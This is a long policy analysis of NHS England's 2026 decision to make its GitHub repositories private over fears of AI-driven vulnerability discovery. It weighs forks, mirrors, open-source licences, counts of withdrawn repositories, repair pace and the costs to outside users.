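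Detecting a difference as large as 11% against 18% would take about 400 independent attempts in each condition. Three conditions would need 1,200 attempts, which would cost at most $6,000 under the limit of $5 per attempt that Yang and colleagues used. Longer attacks would cost about $200,000 in total at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's December test. Building realistic copies of the services would probably be harder than paying for the models, but the whole experiment would still cost little compared with the government's £24 million programme.

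The Government Cyber Coordination Centre planned a second pilot that would extend the scan to closed code. Separate results for open and closed repositories would be useful, because they might show whether publishing makes teams write safer code. But the scanners would have the source in both cases, so the pilot doesn't replace a test in which someone tries to get in without it.

How much public code helps an attacker may well differ between services. A booking website with many hidden exceptions might become much easier to attack when its code is public, while a simple information page might be no easier to attack. That would support closing some repositories and leaving the rest open. Closing all of them would be justified only if the third condition revealed many serious flaws that the second did not, and if those flaws depended on details scattered too widely to remove one repository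 at a time.

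## Whether published code can be withdrawn

When NHS England makes a repository private, it removes the original from public view but not the copies, so anyone who wants code that was public in May can probably still find it. The measure protects new code much better than old code because it hides whatever the team writes afterwards.

By late November about a third of the repositories that campaigners were tracking had gone. Nobody had reported one coming back.

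### What happens when a repository goes private

An administrator can make a repository private in about a minute. GitHub then shows people without access the same "not found" page it shows for a repository that never existed. The code also disappears from GitHub's public search, and search engines gradually remove the pages from their results. Web archives may still hold some of those pages, though they often miss individual files.

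Existing forks of a public repository stay public when the original goes private, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, which was written for the edition of GitHub that organisations run on their own servers. GitHub separates the forks from the original and makes one of them the new parent of the rest, so their owners can keep working together. An older help page, *Changing the visibility of a network*, gives the same rule and adds that the forks survive even if the owner of the original later deletes it. Code that has always been private is easier to take back, because GitHub deletes a private repository's forks along with it.

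A clone is a full copy of a repository, including its history of changes, on someone's own computer. GitHub can't delete clones, even of private repositories. It shows owners how many times a repository was cloned in the past 14 days but not who cloned it, so NHS England can't find out whether a hostile group copied its code in 2023.

GitHub warns that making a repository private also turns off code scanning, which looks for vulnerabilities, unless the owner has a product called Advanced Security. Alerts about outdated components continue. It isn't publicly known whether NHS England has Advanced Security or uses other scanners. A team without either would lose one way of finding flaws in its own code.

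### Who has copies

In June 2025 NHS England's repositories averaged about 1.8 forks each, but the forks were very unevenly spread. According to NHS England's statistics, the NHS.UK account had 239 forks of 27 repositories, or nearly nine each, while NHS Digital had 517 forks of 445. Many of NHS Digital's less popular repositories probably had none. GDS's warning in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that closing a repository might not stop a capable attacker was about popular repositories, which people often fork or mirror. If forks had been the only copies, closure might have worked quite well for obscure code.

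Volunteers made that much less likely. Eden said in early May, before the deadline, that he had helped make sure every NHS repository was backed up. OpenSSF reports that independent researchers had archived the affected code by mid-May. Nobody seems to have published a check that the backup is complete, so it may be missing a few repositories.

Some of the copying began before the order. The *[Unofficial] UK Government Mirror*, a GitHub account that existed by November 2025, holds copies of code from several departments, including the GOV.UK payment service and a Ministry of Justice booking system. Many of these copies are forks, which stay public under GitHub's rule. According to List, the mirror is run by Jonty, who is known for the Electromagnetic Field festival and also keeps a list of government repositories that have disappeared.

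Another volunteer mirror holds code from NHSX, including work on a national database of chest scans and a project to predict delays in handing over ambulance patients. It also has a copy of a tool for mirroring GitHub organisations that "occasionally take down repositories".

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive founded by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code from GitHub and other sites and keeps it after the original is removed. A reader of Eden's article pointed out that Software Heritage had archived NHS code. It copies each repository only from time to time, so its copy may lack the last changes made before a repository was closed.

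Eden also suggested, less convincingly, that Mythos had probably retained copies of the repositories. A model trained on public code may retain parts of it, especially parts that appear in many places, but probably couldn't reproduce a whole obscure repository accurately. An attacker would do better to download a mirror and give it to the model.

Critics say the code had already been copied, but that is partly because some of them copied it in response to the order. NHS England gave its teams twelve days' notice and the plan leaked even earlier, which left plenty of time to make copies. But NHS England could hardly have expected nobody to do so, and some of the code had been public for years.

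### Why the copies are legal

NHS England still owns the copyright in its code, but its licences let other people keep and share copies. The MIT licence, the most common in most of NHS England's accounts, has no end date and no clause that lets the owner revoke it. The Apache licence, the most common in the NHS Connect account, explicitly describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable.

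NHS England can publish the next version of its code under stricter terms, or not at all. But it would have great difficulty withdrawing permission for a version it has already released. It therefore has little basis for asking GitHub to remove a mirror for breach of copyright, provided the mirror follows the licence.

Some repositories may have no licence. GitHub's terms let its users fork any public repository within GitHub, but without a licence they have no general right to publish the code elsewhere.

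Criminals would ignore the licences, but the licences still affect security because they let law-abiding people keep copies where anyone, including criminals, can easily find them. If NHS England had published its code without licences, an attacker might have had to find someone with a private copy.

### Copies go out of date

In May the FSFE correctly objected that withdrawing code doesn't remove existing copies. NHS England's best reply is that those copies don't include later changes. Teams keep changing their software, and each change can introduce a new flaw. If the repository is private, an attacker can't read the new code or see which old flaws the team has fixed.

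To see how much withdrawal helps, suppose someone copies a service's repository on 1 May and NHS England then makes it private. The service has 20 flaws, all visible in the copy. Its team updates it on the first of each month from June to November, and each update adds one new flaw. For simplicity, the team fixes only flaws from the original 20. A fast team fixes two in each update, and a slow team fixes one in every second update. If the service has no team, its code doesn't change.

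| After the November update | Old flaws still in the service | New flaws | Share of current flaws visible in the May copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast team | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Slow team | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| No team | 20 | 0 | 100% |

In the attacker's copy of the fast team's code, 12 of the 20 flaws no longer work. The attacker can't tell which ones without trying them, and each failed attempt might set off an alarm. If the team kept up this pace, it would fix the last old flaw on 1 March 2027. The copy would then reveal no working flaws, but it would still help an attacker understand the design.

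Closure therefore gives the most protection to services whose teams are actively improving them, because existing copies of the code go out of date. Copies of a neglected service's code stay accurate, so an abandoned project that still runs somewhere remains as exposed as it was before closure. Neglected services were also the ones that gave NHS England the best reason to worry about slow repairs.

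Keeping new code private also has limited benefit. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AI models needed the source code for about a third of the flaws they found. At that rate, as a rough estimate, a private repository would hide two of the six new flaws from a similar attacker, who could find the other four by probing the service.

Passwords don't go out of date in the same way. The Planning Inspectorate credential that Kobie described was still working after 18 months.

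A mirror can keep updating its copy of a repository while the original is public. If NHS England closed a repository in November, an attacker might have a copy from the day before, with all the flaws the team had added since May. By closing repositories slowly, NHS England gave up some of the advantage of closing them all at once.

There is also an argument for closing everything that NHS England hasn't made publicly. Suppose it had gone through its 950 or so repositories and closed only the five most dangerous. Anyone comparing the account with a mirror would have known which five to read. Closing all of them hides which ones matter. I think this is a better defence of the blanket rule than anything in the published parts of SDLC-8,

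 but it works only if NHS England closes nearly everything quickly. It could also have avoided the problem by fixing the dangerous five before closing them.

### How many repositories disappeared in May

OpenSSF reports that estimates of the number of closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May. The lower figure matches one that Eden gave in mid-May, when he added that more closures might follow. The source of the higher figure is unclear.

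The higher figure, 850, is probably too high for the number of repositories closed. NHS England had roughly 950 public repositories in June 2025, so closing 850 would have removed about nine-tenths of them, whereas OpenSSF describes the closure as partial. If 850 had closed in May, more than 500 would have had to reopen for only a third to be missing in November, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed. Perhaps 850 was the number of repositories the order covered, and others mistook it for the number already closed.

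The counts may also differ because some people included inactive repositories and others did not. One online directory of public-sector code lists 1,287 repositories in nine NHS England accounts, but only 371 of them as active.

### The count in November

Näder wrote on 23 November that at least 152 repositories had disappeared since the beginning of September. They belonged to four "NHS-related organisations", which he didn't name. He also wrote that about a third of these organisations' repositories had disappeared since May.

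The November figures fit the lower count for May fairly well. If the four organisations are NHS England's four largest GitHub accounts, they had 905 public repositories in June 2025, and a third of that is about 300. Subtracting the 152 that disappeared in the autumn leaves about 150 for May to August, somewhat below Eden's figure of nearly 200. But the accounts probably grew between June 2025 and May 2026. If they had about 1,050 repositories when the order came, a third would be 350, which is about the sum of Eden's figure and the 152 from the autumn.

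On these numbers, NHS England closed most of the first group within days of the deadline, did little over the summer and then started again in September. This is a guess based on rounded figures, and it would be wrong if the four organisations included other NHS bodies, such as the NHS Business Services Authority, which had 138 public repositories in June 2025 and wasn't covered by SDLC-8.

Näder links his figure of 152 to Jonty's list of vanished repositories, so the two are not independent. He doesn't explain how he calculated the share of a third. Anyone can visit a listed repository's old address to check whether it has gone, but that won't show why.

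A repository can vanish from its old address for several reasons:

- Its owner has made it private, as SDLC-8 required.
- Its owner has deleted it. GitHub shows outsiders the same page in both cases.
- Its owner has renamed it or moved it to another account. GitHub normally redirects visitors to the new address, so a careful count can spot this.
- A team has copied the code to a new repository, perhaps on another website, and removed the old one. GitHub has nothing to redirect visitors to, so this looks like a withdrawal.

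Some of these changes would have happened without the order. NHS England has accounts named after bodies that no longer exist, and a team might reasonably tidy them up before the merger with DHSC. The mirror also has climate code from the Met Office, the national weather service, where SDLC-8 didn't apply. List mentions this code while discussing deleted code. A reader commenting on List's article guessed, without offering evidence, that the government had moved its projects to a UK host because GitHub was no longer a good place for them.

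Even so, housekeeping is unlikely to explain most of the missing third, because the losses followed an order to make everything private. Comparing NHS England with a department that had no such order would help to settle this. If the Ministry of Justice, for example, lost 3% of its repositories over the same six months, housekeeping would probably explain only a small part of the NHS figure.

### What stayed public

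About two-thirds of the repositories were still public in November, more than six months after the deadline. The Engineering Board may have approved many exceptions, but SDLC-8 allowed them only for an "exceptional" need, and it would be strange for so many repositories to qualify. More likely, many teams were slow to comply or had nobody looking after their repositories. NHS England was also still withdrawing code in the autumn, which suggests it hadn't finished.

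The withdrawn repositories that Näder describes don't seem to have been chosen because they were the most dangerous. They include primary care services, such as GP services, which might well interest an attacker. But they also include interoperability standards, which set out how systems exchange information. Suppliers need these standards to build software that works with the NHS, so many companies must already have copies, and hiding them protects very little.

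Most of NHS England's repositories are still public on GitHub, so critics can't say that it has hidden all its code. NHS England also can't claim the full protection of a blanket rule, because an attacker who wants to combine details from many repositories can still read the public ones and get at least some of the rest from mirrors.

### Was it temporary?

NHS England told Digital Health News in May that it was restricting access temporarily. By 23 November the restriction had lasted 28 weeks, and Näder saw no sign of a reversal. The 152 autumn withdrawals averaged about 13 a week, so the restriction was still spreading.

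NHS England is not publicly known to have made any repository public again. A few might have returned unnoticed, because people who track missing code are more likely to publicise a loss than a return. But a large reopening would be hard to miss, and NHS England would have had good reason to announce it.

Making a repository public again is as easy as making it private, but preparing it takes more work. GitHub explains that once a repository is public, everyone can see all the changes in it, including those the team made while it was private. Someone would therefore have to check months of work for passwords and other sensitive details first. Programmers may also be less careful about what they put in code that they expect nobody outside to read, which would make the check longer.

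Reopening a repository would not fully restore it. GitHub permanently removes the stars and subscriptions of users who lose access, which makes the project harder to find. Forks also stay separate from the original, so outside developers who kept working on their own copies would have no simple link back to it.

GDS warned in May that closure can become "a one-way door". NHS England could still reopen most of its code within weeks, because the technical obstacles are small. But each month of private work adds to the checking needed before the code can be reopened, and NHS England has set no date for starting it. NHS England hasn't strictly broken its promise that the restriction was temporary, because it never said how long "temporary" would be, but the restriction has so far worked like a permanent policy.

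## Whether closure buys time for repairs, and what it costs

The 28 weeks of closure up to 23 November were useful only if NHS England's teams spent them fixing flaws that an attacker might otherwise have found in the code. NHS England had announced an assessment of AI's effect, which isn't a plan for repairs. Näder's November account tracked the code that disappeared, not the flaws that teams fixed, so it can't show how well they used the time. A count of flaws found and fixed since May would be much better evidence.

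The critics and GDS expect closure to slow repairs, because it reduces the pressure on teams and excludes people who would report flaws. Public code matters when someone first reports a flaw and when the fix is released. Between those two points, a shortage of people to do the work matters much more.

### The steps of a repair

Take the hospital website that lets a patient read other people's letters by changing a number. Removing that flaw takes five steps:

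1. Someone reports it. A patient might notice it by accident, but an outsider who can read the code can look for it deliberately and name the faulty line. Public code helps here.
2. The team does triage, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Staff can read their own code either way. A good outside report saves them some work, but anyone with an AI model can also send them a pile of weak ones.
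3. A programmer writes the fix, perhaps a few lines that check whose letter it is. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends tackling whole classes of flaws as well as single ones, so the programmer should also check appointments and test results for the same mistake. Outsiders can suggest changes to public code, but someone on the team still has to approve them.
4. The team tests the fix, to make sure, for instance, that parents can still read their children's letters. This takes a test system and staff time, and public code makes almost no difference.
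5. The team installs the fix on the live service. If hospitals run their own copies, a public fix reaches them quickly, though it also alerts attackers.

A team can keep a flaw secret during these steps without hiding the whole project. GitHub lets the owners of a public repository prepare a fix in a temporary private copy and publish it when it is ready. This can keep the flaw secret for days or weeks, which is often all the team needs.

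### Checking what the models find

When the government used AI to scan its public code, departments fixed all the critical weaknesses it found. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre doesn't mention anyone closing a repository first. This is good evidence that public bodies can make urgent repairs to public code. It is weaker evidence about ordinary flaws, because departments gave priority to critical and high-risk ones that looked exploitable, and the centre doesn't say how many of the others they fixed.

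Checking the models' reports was the slow part, and when teams filtered them badly, security staff who were already overworked had to do the extra work. Each confirmed flaw then joined the department's normal repair queue. The centre thinks AI may help with repairs too, but finding flaws faster is of little use until repairs also speed up.

AISI ran into the same problem with its own software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for flaws in a test copy of the platform its researchers work on. The easiest method to set up, pointing a commercial coding agent at the private source code and asking for a security review, ended up taking the most human time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices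 or weaknesses that another part of the code already guarded against.

AISI got clearer results when it let models attack the test system, either alone or with a researcher approving each action. Both approaches uncovered a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI fixed the flaws. One model found the route for less than £150, and AISI spent under £1,000 on models in total, but it needed its most experienced engineers to tell which reports mattered.

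NHS England would probably have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The government's two pilots produced about 2.5 findings per repository. At that rate, NHS England's 950 or so repositories would produce about 2,300. If each took an hour to check, checking them all would take one person well over a year, not counting repairs. Applying the pilots' rate to NHS England is a guess, since its code may be better or worse than theirs.

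The same staff also have to install fixes for other people's software, and closing NHS England's repositories does not reduce the number of those fixes. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warns organisations to expect a wave of them as suppliers deal with decades of "technical debt", meaning maintenance they have put off.

### Would closure slow repairs down?

As a rough calculation, suppose a service has 12 flaws and its team fixes two at the end of each month. Counting each flaw once for every month it remains gives an attacker with the code 42 "flaw-months" in which to find one. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, AI models found about two-thirds of the flaws without the code. Suppose the same is true here, and that nobody has a copy of the code.

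| | Time to fix everything | Total flaw-months | Flaw-months an attacker could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code, two fixes a month | 6 months | 42 | 42 |
| Private code, two fixes a month | 6 months | 42 | 28 |
| Private code, one fix a month | 12 months | 78 | 52 |

Closure makes this service safer if the team keeps up its pace of repairs, but the benefit disappears if the team slows by a bit more than a third. If the team relaxes and works half as fast, the service is less safe than it would be with open code. If attackers have copies of the code, closure helps less, and a smaller slowdown could cancel the benefit.

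It is hard to say whether teams would slow down that much. OpenSSF guest authors Kimmich and John think managers choose closure because it "feels decisive", and a manager who believes the problem is solved may well move programmers to other work.

 

But the record suggests that publicity is weak pressure anyway. It didn't get the Planning Inspectorate's credential removed for 18 months, or lead many trusts to install the fix before WannaCry.

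Shortages of money and staff better explain slow repairs. According to the NAO's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, departments in 2024 blamed too little funding, too few staff and weak oversight for the poor cyber resilience of the bodies they oversee. Closing a repository doesn't provide money, staff or oversight. In the government's scan, the pressure to repair came from an organised search with people assigned to follow it up, and NHS England could run such a search on private code too.

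### Reports from outside

The critics' argument about losing outside help is stronger. Reading public code is lawful, but probing a live service without its owner's permission can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act. Closing the code therefore takes away the safest way for honest researchers to look for flaws, while attackers willing to break the law still have several other ways.

Outsiders have reported flaws in NHS code before. In May 2020, the researchers Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague studied the published code of a trial version of the Covid app and reported several weaknesses, including unencrypted data on people's phones. The NCSC said it already knew about most of them and was working on them. The government abandoned that version a month later, so the reports probably did little for the finished app. Harbuz's warning in 2026 also concerned software that he could examine because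 it was open.

These cases involved a famous app and a researcher with early access to Mythos. Most NHS repositories get much less attention, though cheap AI searches like ControlPlane's may change that. Kobie reports that ControlPlane needed only one request to confirm that the Planning Inspectorate's credential still worked. The right response to such a report is to cancel the credential and then check whether anyone else has used it. Making the repository private would not accomplish either step. The check can be impossible after 18 months, because Microsoft keeps sign-in records for at most 30 days unless the customer stores them elsewhere.

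Accepting outside help has its own risks, so teams have to secure the tools they use to receive it. The government found a critical flaw in one repository's automation that an attacker could exploit by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. Such a comment bypassed the repository's protections against changes from strangers.

### Scanning code that is private

Closure also makes it slightly harder for NHS England to use AI on its own code, because someone first has to decide whether an AI company may see the private code. NCSC New Zealand warns that using an online AI service may mean handing over source code and other sensitive information.

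This is a small obstacle. Anyone can already read the versions that were public in May, so NHS England loses nothing by sending those to an AI company. It needs to make a new decision only about later changes. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. AISI's two-week exercise shows that an organisation with the right people can search private code quickly.

The government's second pilot was due to cover closed code, but Chapman gives only combined totals for both pilots. If the totals include the first pilot's findings, the second pilot produced 945 findings, and departments again fixed all the critical ones. Repair times for closed code would help show whether teams neglect code that outsiders can't see.

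### The PHP flaw

The October defect that led the government to take 32 websites offline was in PHP, a programming language that a huge number of websites use. BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*, a short summary of a Guardian report, says a leak forced the developers to rush out a fix. Amazon then saw attempted attacks. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said there were "no indications" of a break-in.

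A vulnerable website was therefore at risk even if its owner had hidden all of the site's own code. A private repository might have concealed which version of PHP a site used, but an attacker could try the attack on every site.

The episode also shows that secrecy is useful while a flaw is being fixed. PHP's source code is public, and its developers needed to keep only that one flaw secret until the fix was ready. When the flaw became known before then, the government bought time by switching websites off, which stops attackers whether or not they have the code. DWP also took systems offline in late November, after an attack that may have involved AI tools, according to Chapman. A hospital would find it much harder to take its patient records offline.

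### What other people lose

The main NHS website uses the NHS.UK frontend, a kit of buttons and forms for NHS websites. Developers usually install it from npm, an online library of ready-made packages. If NHS England made the kit's GitHub repository private, the npm package would still work and no website would fail that day. But outside developers would lose the history of changes, the public list of known bugs and the place to report new ones.

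Some other projects would break immediately. Analysts often write programs that download shared code straight from GitHub, and those downloads fail once the repository is private. Someone then has to work out what went wrong, find a mirror and decide whether to trust it.

Closure can also make other organisations less secure. Suppose a hospital runs a copy of an NHS England program that it downloaded in May. In September, NHS England finds a serious flaw, fixes it in the private repository and updates its own service. The hospital's copy still has the flaw, and the hospital may not know. NHS England can warn the users it knows about, but GitHub doesn't show who downloaded the code.

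The cost of duplicated work is harder to estimate. NHS England's code had about 1,700 forks in June 2025, though many people fork a project and never use it. If one fork in ten belonged to a team that now had to spend five days, at £400 a day, writing something NHS England would have published, the total would be £340,000, but the one in ten, the five days and the £400 are all guesses.

That is small compared with the cost of a serious attack. The health department estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, so closure would justify £340,000 of duplicated work if it reduced the chance of an attack on that scale by only about 0.4 percentage points. NHS England could reasonably accept that cost if it had evidence that closure reduced the risk even slightly. The calculation leaves out lost security fixes and public scrutiny, which are harder to price.

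The loss of scrutiny grows over time as the methods behind published statistics change. Suppose NHS England invites 10,000 people to a screening test and 7,000 attend, a rate of 70%. If an analyst then removes 500 people who had moved away before their invitations arrived, the rate rises to 74%, although the same 7,000 people attended. A reader with the current code can see that the method changed, but a reader with only a copy from May, which explains just the old figure, might think the screening programme had improved. Analysts could explain the change in a careful written note, but they might forget to write one.

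Suppliers have a similar problem with the interoperability standards on Näder's list. A company with an old copy of a standard can keep building software to it, but its product may mishandle records once the standard changes. NHS England therefore has to give suppliers the new version somehow.

NHS England has to check every repository whether the code is public or private, but SDLC-8 adds the work of requesting exceptions. If a team spent an hour on each request and the Engineering Board spent 15 minutes, requests for all 950 or so repositories would take about 1,200 hours that could otherwise go to repairs.

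### Sharing code privately

NHS England can reduce many of these drawbacks by sharing private code with the people who need it. GitHub lets an owner invite outside users to a private repository, so suppliers could have access and hospitals that run an NHS England program could still get its updates. This would prevent much of the duplicated work while keeping the code from strangers casually looking for targets.

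It works best for people who already know the code exists. A developer at a hospital can't search for a private project, and may write the same thing again without learning that NHS England had solved the problem. Someone also has to approve each account and close it when its owner changes jobs. If 200 trusts each nominated three developers, NHS England would have 600 outside accounts to manage, and an attacker who stole one password might be able to read everything that account could open.

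The MIT licence lets anyone who receives the code publish it, including a hospital that received it privately. To keep shared code secret, NHS England would have to release new versions under different terms and get each recipient to agree to them.
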